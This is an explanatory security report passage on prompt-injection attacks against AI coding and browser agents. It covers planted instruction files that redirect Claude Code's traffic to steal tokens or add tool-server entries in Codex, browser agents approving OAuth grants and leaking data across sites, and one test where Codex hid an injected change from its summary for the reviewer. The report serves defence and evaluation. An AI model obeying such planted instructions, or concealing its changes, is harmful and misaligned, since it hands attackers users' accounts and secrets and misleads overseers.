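Weizman and Samet then wrote a file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally reads CLAUDE.md. (Cornelißen notes that since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md.) They found Claude much harder to fool and had to target a different setting.

Claude Code runs on the user's machine, but for each step it sends the context over the internet to Anthropic and receives the model's answer. In their file, the researchers asked the agent to change the address for these requests, on the pretext that the company had an internal gateway. The new address belonged to the researchers, so their server received each request along with the user's login token. When they presented a captured token to Anthropic's service, it treated them as the victim, so they had taken over the account without running any code on the victim's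 machine.

The redirection also lets an attacker answer in the model's place. An injection normally has to get the model (the policy $\pi$ in the earlier notation) to choose a bad action. After the redirection, the attacker's server supplies the actions, so the real model's training against injection no longer protects the agent. The server could, for example, return commands to run with the sandbox turned off.

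This full control began the next time Claude Code started in the same folder. To make it begin sooner, the file also contained an instruction for the agent to start a helper agent, which connected through the new address immediately.

| What the researchers tested | What happened | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with the attacker's file | Codex changed its settings and ran the command | Over 90% |
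| Claude Code with the researchers' file | Claude Code redirected its traffic, exposing the login token | About 50% |
| Claude Code with the same file, through a helper agent | The researchers ran code within the same session | About 20% |

Reports differ on what the 50% figure refers to. VPNLab and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* apply it to the whole chain, up to running the attacker's commands. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying that Claude "followed through on this about 50% of the time", where "this" in its account means the change of address. David also applies the figure to the leaked token, so the narrower reading is more likely.

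The two rates are a poor comparison of the products' security because one file came from an attacker and the other from researchers who adapted their approach to Claude Code, and the files contained different instructions. The damage also differed in scope. The Codex entry affected every project on the machine, while the Claude Code change affected one folder, though the stolen token worked from anywhere.

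### What the customer's machine does and doesn't prove

Forever Security saw the planted file on a real machine and an agent trying to install the package listed in it. The company says it blocked the installation before any code ran. It saw the delivery through a web page, the completed attack on Codex and the theft of Claude Code's token only in its own reproductions. The researchers wrote the Claude Code file themselves, so the case provides no evidence that criminals have used that method.

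Nobody knows how the file got into the folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the researchers assume that a browser downloaded it from a compromised website. The demonstration shows that this route works, but the file could also have arrived in an archive or through a chat app, or someone could have saved it there without knowing what it was.

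It is also unclear what the package would have done. David, citing the security company Checkmarx, writes that function-color belonged to a campaign that delivered malware to Windows systems. But the planted file relied on a macOS-only tool. The attacker may have had a newer version for Macs or combined incompatible parts.

Forever Security's figures for how many people are exposed also call for caution. It says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but its customers are companies, and one employee doing this once may be enough for a company to count. VPNLab adds that Claude Code started more than 1,300 times from Downloads on customers' machines, but without the total number of sessions there is no way to tell whether this is common. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, which matters because an agent could itself visit the page that delivers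 the file. All these numbers come from the company's own monitoring, and nobody outside has checked them.

Its executive summary goes too far in claiming that the attack requires no human mistake, because someone has to start an agent in a folder full of files from strangers. That mistake is easy to make, particularly for a user who wants help tidying the folder, but both vendors advise users to start the agent in the project's own folder.

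### Is there really nothing to patch?

According to VPNLab, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research. Weizman and Samet say "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch." They argue that an agent is working as designed when it obeys the instruction file in its folder, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page.

Vendors have given similar answers to related reports. Mindgard, an AI security company, objects in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that a user who approves a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI also approves every later change to every file in it. Mindgard reported problems of this kind to three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. Anthropic and Microsoft also cited the folder-trust prompt when they declined separate reports from Forever Security about their built-in browsers. Weizman told Help Net Security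 that an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone clicks "Trust" and the prompt provides "zero protection".

The vendors' position is reasonable for a project folder, where the user knows roughly who can change the files and can review the changes. It is much weaker for the Downloads folder, whose contents change whenever the user saves something from the web. An earlier decision to trust that folder is little reason to trust the files added since.

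OpenAI had a better argument in an earlier case. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious code library wrote an AGENTS.md file into a project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk, since a compromised library is dangerous anyway. The attacker in that test could already run code, whereas the attacker in the Downloads case starts with only a text file and needs the agent to run code.

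An older flaw in Cursor also suggests that vendors can help prevent this. According to the public record for CVE-2025-54135, Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited certain existing settings files, but not before it created new ones. If a project had no tool-server file yet, an injected instruction could lead the agent to create one with the attacker's entry in it, which could run the attacker's command on the user's machine without approval. Cursor's developers treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 1.3.9.

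The Codex attack ends similarly, with the agent having written its own tool-server entry. Anthropic has also fixed flaws of this kind. ETN reports that Check Point found flaws in Claude Code that let a file in a project start a malicious tool server without a warning, or send the user's session through an attacker's server. Exploiting them didn't require fooling the model, because the project's files already contained the harmful settings.

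Weizman and Samet are right that no vendor can stop an agent from following instruction files without removing a feature that people want, but a vendor can limit what those files can change. The comparison with browsers supports this, since browser makers responded to phishing by adding warnings about known phishing pages. There are good reasons for an instruction file to specify how to run a project's tests, but few for it to add a program to every future session on the machine. The software could always ask the user before allowing that, or keep the settings file out of the agent's reach.

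### Where each attack could have been stopped

In the Cursor case, the step to block was creating the tool-server file. An approval prompt at that point would have let the user refuse.

In Zenity's attack, the best time to ask the employee for confirmation was just before OpenClaw saved the new chat channel. Reading a business document never requires letting a new person give the agent orders, so a request to add a channel would have looked odd to the employee. The confirmation would have to come through something the agent can't operate, because an agent that can edit its settings may also be able to click "yes". Later checks are less reliable because once the attacker has a channel, a confirmation prompt sent by chat may go to the attacker.

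Okta's test began after the attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account, so only the Keychain could still have stopped the attack. If macOS had required the owner's password or fingerprint every time it released a token, an attacker with only that account could not have provided either. The test assumed that the user had already given up this protection.

With Claude Code, the last good opportunity to protect the token was when the address changed. Help Net Security says that the program normally asks a person to approve such a change, and a user who refused would have kept the token safe. After the next request, the user has to replace the token as well as restore the old address.

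The simplest precaution was to start Codex outside the Downloads folder. If it did start there, the step to block was the change to the machine-wide settings. Forever Security's software intervened later, when the agent went to install the package. In the company's own reproduction, Codex changed its settings before it installed anything. If the customer's agent followed the same order, the software stopped the malware but left the tool-server entry in place, and Codex would have tried to run the attacker's command again the next time it started.

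## How a hijacked agent grants outsiders access to online accounts

The tool-server entry that Codex added was a few lines in a file on the user's own machine. An agent signed in to online accounts can also add connections that the account provider stores, and these keep working when the machine is off. The best known is the OAuth grant, which an agent that operates the browser can create with a click on a web page.

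### The consent flow

Suppose Ines wants a scheduling app to read her Google calendar. Google uses the OAuth 2.0 protocol for this, and the usual version for an app with its own server works as follows.

1. Ines clicks "Sign in with Google" in the app. The app sends her browser to a page on Google's own site, along with the app's identity and a list of the permissions it wants, known as scopes.
2. Google checks whether she is logged in. If her browser holds a valid session cookie, she only has to choose an account.
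3. A consent page shows the app's name and the scopes. Ines clicks "Allow".
4. Google sends her browser back to the app with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
5. The app's server presents the code to Google, with proof that it belongs to the app that made the request. It receives an access token and, if the app asked for access while Ines is away, a refresh token.
6. The app attaches the access token to each request for calendar data. When that token expires, usually after about an hour, the app uses the refresh token to get another.

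Ines decides on the consent page whether to grant access, and everything after that is automatic. If an agent is operating her browser and clicks to approve, Google receives the same click from the same logged-in session and records it as her consent. The code exchange in steps 4 and 5 protects the tokens from someone spying on the browser, but it doesn't protect Ines if the app belongs to the attacker, because Google then delivers the tokens to the attacker's server as designed.

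### Why two-factor login does not help

Two-factor login protects step 2 by asking for something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Ines passed that check when she logged in, and her session cookie proves it, so the agent doesn't have to pass it again. The attacker's app doesn't have to pass it either, because it uses tokens and never visits the login page.

A second factor can still help if the service requires it again just before a sensitive change, a practice called step-up authentication. GitHub, for example, requires users to confirm their identity before they add an SSH key, unless they have done so recently. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies to add step-up checks to the apps their agents use.

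An attacker who hijacks a browser agent can steal login codes sent by email if the user's inbox is open in the browser. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser agent that began when a user asked for a summary of recent emails. Hidden instructions in one email led the agent to run the researchers' program inside the logged-in browser. The researchers then requested a login to the victim's Slack account. Slack emailed a confirmation code, the program read it from the open Gmail session, and the researchers used it to log in.

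They took over accounts on X and Claude.ai in a similar way. The Claude.ai account also gave them access to whatever the victim had connected to it, such as Google Drive and a calendar. An emailed code offers little protection if the agent can read the inbox. A hardware key that someone has to touch is much better because the agent can't touch it, though a user who expects the request may do so anyway.

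### Two file-sharing apps that worked

SquareX, which sells a browser extension for blocking web attacks, showed how an agent can grant an outsider OAuth access while carrying out a user's task. Security Boulevard's *Browser AI Agents* (2025) republishes the company's account of a June 2025 demonstration with Browser Use, an open-source framework for browser agents. The user asked the agent to research Silicon Valley startups and send the summary to a colleague through a file-sharing website, but didn't specify which website.

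The agent searched for such a website. The top result was an advertisement for InboxIQ Share, an app standing in for an attacker's. The agent clicked "Get started", reached Google's genuine consent page, and gave the app permission to see, edit, create and delete all the user's Google Drive files. It then sent the summary through the app. The colleague received it, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

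In October 2025, SquareX repeated the exercise with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. According to Security Boulevard's *3 Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* (2025), the task was almost the same, and manipulated rankings put the app, now called ShareDocs, at the top of the search results. Comet gave the app permission to read, write and send email from the user's Gmail account, and to see and download every file in the user's Google Drive. A company's web filter would not have blocked the consent page, because the page belonged to Google.

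Email access makes the second grant more dangerous because the attacker could write to the victim's colleagues from the victim's address. If those colleagues also use agents, the messages could carry further injections. TechRadar's *Thousands of organizations have a new unexpected employee onboard* reports that the June demonstration also gave access to an email account, but SquareX's description mentions only Google Drive.

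SquareX's demonstrations don't support its conclusion that agents have replaced employees as the weakest link in an organisation. SquareX describes one successful case for each product, gives no success rate, and didn't test any employees. The unfamiliar brand and excessive permissions might have stopped a person, as SquareX says, but phishing through consent pages exists because people approve such requests too. SquareX also doesn't say whether Google had reviewed its test apps. Google normally shows a warning before the consent page if an unreviewed app asks for this much access, and it would be useful to know whether the agents clicked past one.

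The agents tested are also old. SquareX's Audrey Adeline said in IT Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* that Comet's security had already improved a lot, though not enough. The OpenClaw agent that Varonis tested in 2026 stopped at a malicious consent screen. The demonstrations therefore show that an agent can approve such a grant, but they provide very little evidence of how often a current one would.

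### Deception and injection

The two OAuth demonstrations do not appear to be prompt injection, because SquareX describes no planted instructions in either of them. The attacker built a website that offered a real service under false pretences, and the agent signed up because the user's task called for such a service. SquareX's *Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* lists the Comet case as a "malicious workflow", separately from attacks that put instructions in trusted apps. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of web agents, also treats this kind of social engineering as a separate risk.

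SquareX also tested injected instructions on Comet. The user asked the agent to open Gmail and complete any pending tasks. One email contained a request to share all company documents with an outside address. Comet opened Google Drive and gave that address edit access to one file after another, despite warnings that the recipient was outside the organisation.

This case is borderline because the user had asked the agent to do what the emails requested, and He and colleagues don't count that as injection. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome is a clearer example because the user asked only for a summary. In one version, the planted program gave the researchers' account access to view and edit every file in the victim's Google Drive.

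| Demonstration | What led the agent to act | Lasting access for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SquareX, Browser Use | A deceptive website | Control of all Google Drive files |
| SquareX, Comet and ShareDocs | A deceptive website | Gmail, and a view of all Google Drive files |
| SquareX, Comet and the emailed task | Instructions in an email | Edit access to Google Drive files |
| Zenity, Claude in Chrome | Hidden instructions in an email | Edit access to Google Drive files |

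Zenity's evidence has the same weaknesses as SquareX's. Zenity gives no success rates and has a commercial interest. CTech reports that Zenity announced a $125 million funding round in the week it presented the research. SecurityWeek's description of the attack chain as "zero-click" doesn't fit the Google Drive version very well. In that version, the injection led Claude to propose a plan that included Google Drive, and the user had to approve it. Many users probably would approve it, because a plan to read emails and help with Drive looks harmless.

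Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. The first report was eventually marked "informative", and Anthropic ruled the second ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. Zenity wrote that the weaknesses still existed when it published.

The difference between deception and injection matters for defence. A filter that looks for instructions addressed to an AI would have found nothing on the ShareDocs website. A check on whether the agent's action suited the task would probably have missed the problem too, because the user wanted a file-sharing service. But the permission was too broad, since sending one summary doesn't require access to a whole mailbox. A useful check would have had to compare the permission scopes with the task.

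No published test appears to show planted text leading an agent to approve an OAuth grant. The risk is an inference from the agent's permissions, though a fairly safe one. SquareX's agents clicked through the consent page when the task seemed to need it, and an injection can give an agent a reason to think it does.

### When a grant outlives a password change

People who suspect that someone else has access to their account usually change the password. At Google, whether this ends an app's access depends on the scopes (permissions) the app was granted.

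Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) announced that a password change would revoke the access and refresh tokens covered by a new policy, including those of mail apps. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* still limits the rule to "certain products" and names apps that use mail scopes. A grant with only calendar access stays valid after the password changes, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid* by Nylas, a company whose software connects other firms' apps to mail and calendars.

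Under this rule, a new password should have cut off SquareX's ShareDocs app, which had asked for Gmail access. SquareX's other app, InboxIQ Share, had asked only for Google Drive, so its grant would probably have survived. SquareX didn't test this, but if the rule works as described, the app with the broader permissions would have been easier to remove.

A refresh token can also stop working for other reasons. Nylas' *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?* lists six months without use, too many active tokens for the same account, and a seven-day limit for apps still in test mode. These limits don't help a victim much, since an attacker can keep a token valid by using it occasionally. Removing the app from the account's list of connected apps is the dependable remedy.

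When a hijacked agent shares a Google Drive file with an attacker, Google attaches the permission to the file and gives it to the attacker's own account. The attacker then no longer needs the victim's password, session or tokens to reach the file. Zenity says its access would survive password changes, the end of all sessions and a reset of two-factor login, which follows from how file sharing works.

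### Other connections an account page offers

Ines's code host, cloud console and mailbox each have settings that can give an outsider lasting access. Five of these settings come up most often.

An **API key** that the agent creates works like a stolen one. Most services display a new key only once, so the agent has to copy it and send it to the attacker at that moment. An **app on a code host** gets access to the repositories that the user selects, much like an app with an OAuth grant. A **webhook** makes a service send a message to a given address whenever a certain event occurs, such as a new comment. It passes information out but doesn't let the recipient change anything.

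A **mail-forwarding rule** sends the attacker copies of incoming mail. These can include password-reset links and login codes, so one rule may give the attacker access to several other accounts. On a code host, the agent can add the attacker's public **SSH key** to the victim's account, while the attacker keeps the matching private key. No secret has to leave the victim's machine, so a defence that checks for outgoing secrets would not detect this.

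*WASP* (2025), a benchmark by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta, tests several ways a hijacked agent can grant this access and includes a working copy of the code host GitLab. The user asks the agent to do something small, such as add a thumbs-up to an issue in which the attacker has planted instructions. The attacker's goals include creating an access token, adding an SSH key that lasts ten years, setting up a webhook and making an outsider an owner of the project.

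| What the agent adds | Does it expire? | Where the owner can see it | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key or access token | Depends on the service; many last until someone revokes them | The service's page for keys or tokens | An access token is a goal in Evtimov and colleagues' benchmark |
| App on a code host | Not normally | Installed apps, in the account or organisation settings | None known; inferred from the agent's permissions |
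| Webhook | Not normally | Settings of the project or repository | A goal in the same benchmark |
| Mail-forwarding rule | Not normally | Mail settings, under forwarding or filters | None known; inferred from the agent's permissions |
| SSH key | Only if it has an expiry date | The account's list of SSH keys | A goal in the same benchmark, and a success in *ASPIRE* |

The webhook belongs to the project, so someone who checks only their own account settings would miss it. They would also miss a deploy key, which is an SSH key for a single repository, or a new project member.

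### Evidence that agents add them

The benchmark also has a copy of a discussion forum. Across all the benchmark's goals, agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16–86% of cases, depending on the model, but completed the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited abilities. An agent that set out to create an access token could easily get lost before sending the token anywhere. The paper doesn't break down the results by goal, so it is unclear whether, for example, an SSH key was easier to obtain than a webhook.

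Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that the original attacks no longer worked on newer models, so they wrote stronger ones for the same 12 GitLab goals. These succeeded in 17% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence. For some goals, the researchers revised the planted text until it worked. One of those goals was adding an outsider as project owner, so an injection could grant at least that kind of access.

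*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports lower attack success rates for newer models on 42 adapted tasks. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded in two tasks when it ran Qwen3.8-27B and in three when it ran GPT-5.6-Luna. About half of the tasks took place on the forum, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks involving keys and webhooks.

The most direct evidence that a hijacked agent can register an outsider's SSH key comes from *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for generating attacks on agents. In one of its test cases, a user asked an agent to check whether any pull requests in a repository needed attention. An outsider had left a comment on an issue that looked like a configuration record for the project's automated builds and listed a key as waiting to be registered. The agent registered the key on the user's account. It did this in a test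 environment by calling a tool made for registering keys, whereas a browser agent would have to navigate a settings page.

That comment worked because adding keys is normal work for a developer's agent, and NVIDIA's poisoned pull request worked for much the same reason. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes this point about the GitLab goals in general by pairing them with legitimate uses. A deploy key might be for a build server, a webhook might be for a team's notification system, and a new owner might be the startup's new technical lead. To tell these uses from an attack, a monitor would have to know what the user asked for as well as what the agent did.

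The argument about the code-host app and the mail-forwarding rule rests on what a logged-in session can do. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a sandbox for browser agents, supports it indirectly. The paper uses scripts in place of an agent that an attacker fully controls, and they carry out all 12 GitLab goals directly in the browser. The scripts don't test whether a model would obey an injection, but they show that ordinary browser actions are enough to achieve these goals once it does.

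An agent can also install an app or set up mail forwarding by filling in a form. Gmail sends a confirmation code to the new forwarding address, but this only confirms that the recipient wants the mail, and here the recipient is the attacker. Gmail may also ask the user to verify their identity if the change looks risky, which could stop an agent unless the answer is in the inbox.

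## How a hijacked agent sends out API keys and tokens

To give an attacker a copy of an existing secret, an agent has to find it and put it somewhere the attacker can read. Neither step requires unusual behaviour, because programs keep secrets in predictable places and much of an agent's ordinary work is copying text. Registering an outsider's SSH key, by contrast, gives the attacker new access without sending out any secret.

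### Where secrets lie

Programs often receive keys through environment variables, which are named values set when the program starts. A program usually passes its variables to any program it launches, so a key intended for one tool may also reach the agent's command line. Configuration files, like the .env file in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, store the same kind of values on disk. Developers sometimes save keys in repositories too, either for convenience or by accident. Deleting a key from the current version of the code leaves it in the repository's history.

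The user's accounts give the agent access to other secrets. The browser stores session cookies, which keep the user logged in. Mailboxes accumulate login codes, reset links and passwords for shared accounts. A password manager encrypts its contents, but that protects little once the user has unlocked it, because an agent that operates the browser can also operate the manager's extension.

Coding agents also leave secrets on the disk. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) surveys the files of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI. Kramer works at SpecterOps, which carries out authorised break-ins for clients, and built a free toolkit that locates these files.

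Codex and Claude Code each keep a login file that may contain an access token and a refresh token. Anyone who copies these tokens may be able to impersonate the user. Claude Code's settings can also contain API keys and cloud credentials. The entries for tool servers may hold or point to credentials for code hosts, databases and ticketing systems. An intruder can also learn from the settings which commands the agent may run without asking.

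Session transcripts are easier to overlook. They record the agent's work and can include passwords the user typed into a prompt, commands containing a key, and debugging output. Even after a developer moves a key from a settings file to a safer place, a copy may remain in an earlier transcript. Kramer writes that local agent data is easier to read than browser data or most other credential material on a machine.

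Kramer's survey assumes an attacker who already runs code on the computer, so it doesn't test prompt injection. But an endpoint agent has the user's permissions and could read the same files unless a sandbox prevented it. The toolkit is open source, so anyone can check the file locations. Kramer shows sample output from his own machines and doesn't measure how often other people's files contain a secret that still works.

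### Ways out

Once an agent has read a secret, it can send the secret out through almost any channel that carries text. The most general is a web request. Opening a page or loading an image sends an address to a server, and that address can contain the secret. An agent researching a question may visit dozens of unfamiliar sites, so one more visit doesn't stand out. In the attack that redirected Claude Code's traffic, the login token was sent out in the normal requests to the model.

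Filling in forms is one of the main reasons people use browser agents, and some legitimate forms ask for an API key, for example to connect two services.

An agent can also send a secret in a message. In Varonis' simulations, the OpenClaw agent found staging credentials in the inbox and emailed them to "Dan", the supposed colleague who had asked for them. It needed only the tools a mail assistant normally uses. Office workers often ask colleagues for logins, so the attacker may not need to disguise the request.

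Finally, an agent can post the secret in a public comment on a code host or forum, where the attacker can read it without needing a server to receive the data. A company's network filter is unlikely to block the post, because it has to allow traffic to the code host for normal work.

One precaution is to search outgoing text for known secrets and mask them. In Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how the coding agent OpenHands masked its GitHub token this way but still leaked it. The leak was possible because such a filter misses a secret that the agent has rewritten in another form.

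### The same-origin policy

Since 1995, browsers have had a rule, called the same-origin policy, that prevents one website from reading another. Suppose Ines has her bank's website open in one tab and an unfamiliar website in another. Both pages can run scripts, which are small programs that a website sends to the browser. Without the policy, a script on the unfamiliar site could read the bank's page and do a lot of damage.

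Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, set out the rule formally. The origin of a page $w$ combines three parts of its address:

$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w), \text{host}(w), \text{port}(w))$$

The scheme is usually http or https, the host is the name of the website, and the port is a number that distinguishes services on the same host. A script running on page $w_k$ may read data belonging to page $w_s$ only if $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$. A page loaded over http therefore cannot read the same site's pages loaded over https, because the schemes differ.

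The rule also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as a news site does with an advertisement. Neither page's script can read the other page's contents.

The policy restricts scripts but not people. Ines can copy her account number from the bank's page and paste it into a form elsewhere, because the browser treats that as her decision. An agent can do the same. When it reads the bank's page, the text becomes part of its context $H_t$, and if it then opens the unfamiliar site, it can type the account number into a form there. The data moves from one site to the other even though the browser enforces the policy throughout and no script reads anything it shouldn't. If text planted on the second site caused this, the attacker has obtained data that the policy was designed to keep the site's scripts from reading.

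Blocking every transfer between websites would make the agent far less useful. Booking a flight for the dates in an email, for example, requires the agent to read one site and write to another. But the browser can't distinguish a transfer the user wanted from one an attacker requested.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how small failures combine to do more harm. Planted text that can only add false statements to a conversation may mislead the user. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the chat history. If it can fetch private data too, the attacker can obtain that data. The report also notes that many agentic browsers run weeks or months behind on security patches, so an attacker might combine an injection with a conventional browser flaw.

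### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven commercial browser agents handle this boundary. They ran the tests on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages on two domains, placed one page inside another, and asked each agent what it could see and do. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser both with and without Agent Mode, which lets the agent operate pages.

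| Agent | Reads frames from other websites | Reads masked passwords | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
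| Edge with Copilot, Brave Leo, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Atlas and Claude in Chrome could report the characters of a masked password, which the page shows as a row of dots. A user who types a password may therefore expose it to the agent before submitting it.

To steal data by itself, an agent must be able to both read across sites and act on a page. Copilot in Edge, for example, could freely read several tabs from different websites but couldn't type anything into them. Firefox restricted reading the most. Its agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. These limits make an agent safer but much less useful.

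The researchers demonstrated actual theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, a page obtained the contents of another website's page embedded in it, and in the other, the embedded page obtained the contents of the page around it. The second is the more realistic danger because banks and similar sites usually don't let other websites display them in a frame, while many ordinary sites display other companies' advertisements.

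Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the necessary abilities, but they didn't find a working injection for any of the three, and they didn't try hard to find one. Their basic test was to ask the agent to do what the page instructed, which He and colleagues wouldn't count as an injection. Atlas complied and the other three refused. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked an end-to-end injection attack. The evidence does have that gap, but it is a weak reason to leave the design unchanged, because other researchers have repeatedly found injections that work on these products.

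Claude in Chrome worried the researchers most. The browser extension has permission to access every website, and it could run its own scripts inside pages and frames, including frames from other websites. An attacker who controlled it could therefore run scripts as well as click and type.

Memory can also carry data across sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed all the animals that a fictional Alice liked, although the researchers had spread this information over separate pages. The agent might similarly repeat a secret it saw on one site while working on another.

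The paper says Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully, and it lists Perplexity among the companies that hadn't answered. The University of Washington's article says Perplexity declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, and Microsoft's browser was among the more restricted ones, but the test pages are public, so anyone can repeat the checks. The paper recommends that people avoid these browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are slightly milder in their answers for the public, where they advise caution and warn particularly against Claude in Chrome.

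### How much leaks, and where

Wang and colleagues, at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley, measured how often agents copy private data from one website to another. In each run, the user asked an agent to do a task on a page with private information, such as an insurance account, and then a harmless task on a second page that contained planted text. An attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. The researchers generated imitation websites with GPT-5.4 for most of the tests and used saved copies of real pages for a few.

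Researchers ran the open-source browser BrowserOS 100 times for each pairing of private page and destination. With GPT-5.4 as its model and planted text written by people, the browser's agent leaked data into a mock Reddit page in 3–42% of runs, depending on the kind of data. The range rose to 31–73% when another model revised the text over repeated trials. On a mock Google Forms page, the agent leaked data in 81–100% of runs even with the human-written text.

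Atlas showed a similar difference, though with only three runs per pairing. It leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms and in 12 of 30 on GitHub. Perhaps typing personal details into a form seems more normal than posting them in a bug report. The difference could also arise because the attacker controlled the whole form but only a comment or an issue on GitHub.

These rates probably overstate the danger from a stranger who plants text and waits for an agent to read it. The researchers matched each injection to the private information the agent had just handled, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess what the user had done beforehand. The data also consisted of things like orders and account details, and an agent might be less likely to send out an API key.

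BrowserOS also leaked data without any attacker. The researchers embedded a private page in another website's page and had the user ask the agent to write a summary of everything in a text box on the outer page. The agent included the private data every time. Because this is close to what the user had asked for, it is weak evidence about the model's judgement, but it does show that a user can cause a leak by accident. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained planted text.

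### The puzzle that ended in a repository

The Washington tests used made-up pages about Alice. LayerX, a browser security company, targeted login details in a private account. It published the work on 29 June 2026 as BioShocking, named after a video game whose main character obeys a trigger phrase.

The user opens a web page with a puzzle and asks the agent to win it. The game rewards wrong answers, so the agent learns that normal rules don't apply. The last step is to copy some text from another address, which leads to the user's own GitHub repository, where the researchers had left a file of SSH login details. Because the user is logged in to GitHub, the agent can copy the details and enter them in the game. A script on the game's page could not have read the repository, so this is the same-origin problem from the example of Alice's animals, except that the agent leaks a credential.

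LayerX reports that all six products it tested (Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension) gave up the login details. It attributes this to the agents applying the game's logic to a real account. That may be right, but LayerX doesn't describe testing a page that asked for the same text without a game, so it is unclear how much the puzzle contributed. It also doesn't say how many times it ran the test.

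Like SquareX's test with the emailed task, this case is borderline as an injection, because the user had asked the agent to follow the game's steps. Still, no reasonable user would expect a puzzle to involve their employer's repository. LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before reading from a logged-in account, which would have made the repository's involvement obvious to the user.

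The results are also older than the publication date suggests. LayerX sent its reports to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report, the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied, and Anthropic's patch failed. Nobody outside LayerX appears to have published a repeat of the test.

### From a calendar invitation to the disk and the password manager

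A browser also stops ordinary web pages from reading files on the user's computer, but Comet's agent could read them. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that began with a calendar invitation containing planted instructions. When the user asked Comet to handle the invitation, the agent also opened folders on the computer, read files and sent their contents to the researchers. The attack took less than a minute.

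For a developer, those files could include the login files and transcripts in Kramer's survey, SSH keys, and cloud tokens. Zenity mentions such secrets as possible losses, and an attacker who got them would no longer have needed the browser.

Comet displayed safety warnings during the attack, but by then it had already sent the data out. Zenity concludes that detection is useless if the agent can't stop in time. That is nearly true for this kind of theft, because nobody can call back a copied file. But a user who noticed a late warning and understood what had happened would still know which keys to replace.

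Zenity found a related attack on the password manager 1Password. According to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers*, the user had to have the 1Password extension installed and unlocked. Comet could then extract secrets or change settings by using the extension as the owner would. Channel Insider's *Zenity Labs Discloses Critical Exploits in Agentic Browsers* reports that an attacker could take over the whole 1Password account.

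1Password said the root cause was in Comet and issued advice on tighter settings. 1Password is right that the attack didn't exploit a flaw in its encryption. But an unlocked password manager gives access to whoever is using the browser, which is less safe once an agent uses the browser too. Locking the vault while the agent works would have blocked this route, though users would have to type the master password more often.

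On 3 March, Zenity Labs (2026) announced a family of flaws it calls PleaseFix. It says they affect several agentic browsers, but the attacks it details concern Comet. Perplexity had known about the flaw since October 2025 and fixed it before Zenity published. The fix is some confirmation that the problem existed, but it doesn't show how reliably the attack worked, and Zenity again gives no success rate.

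### Three agents in the build pipeline

Software teams also run agents in build pipelines, with no user present. A build pipeline is a series of jobs that start automatically when something happens in a repository, such as when someone proposes a change. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. Maintainers store the secrets a job needs in the repository's settings, and GitHub passes them to the job, often as environment variables. One of these jobs can be an AI agent that checks proposed changes for security problems or sorts incoming bug reports.

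The agent then reads text from strangers on a machine that holds the project's secrets, and it can post replies in public. This standard set-up has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan, helped by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, exploited this set-up in agents from three vendors. He called the attack "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct malware. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* notes that the attacker doesn't need such a server or a fake login page, because both the instructions and the stolen secrets pass through GitHub.

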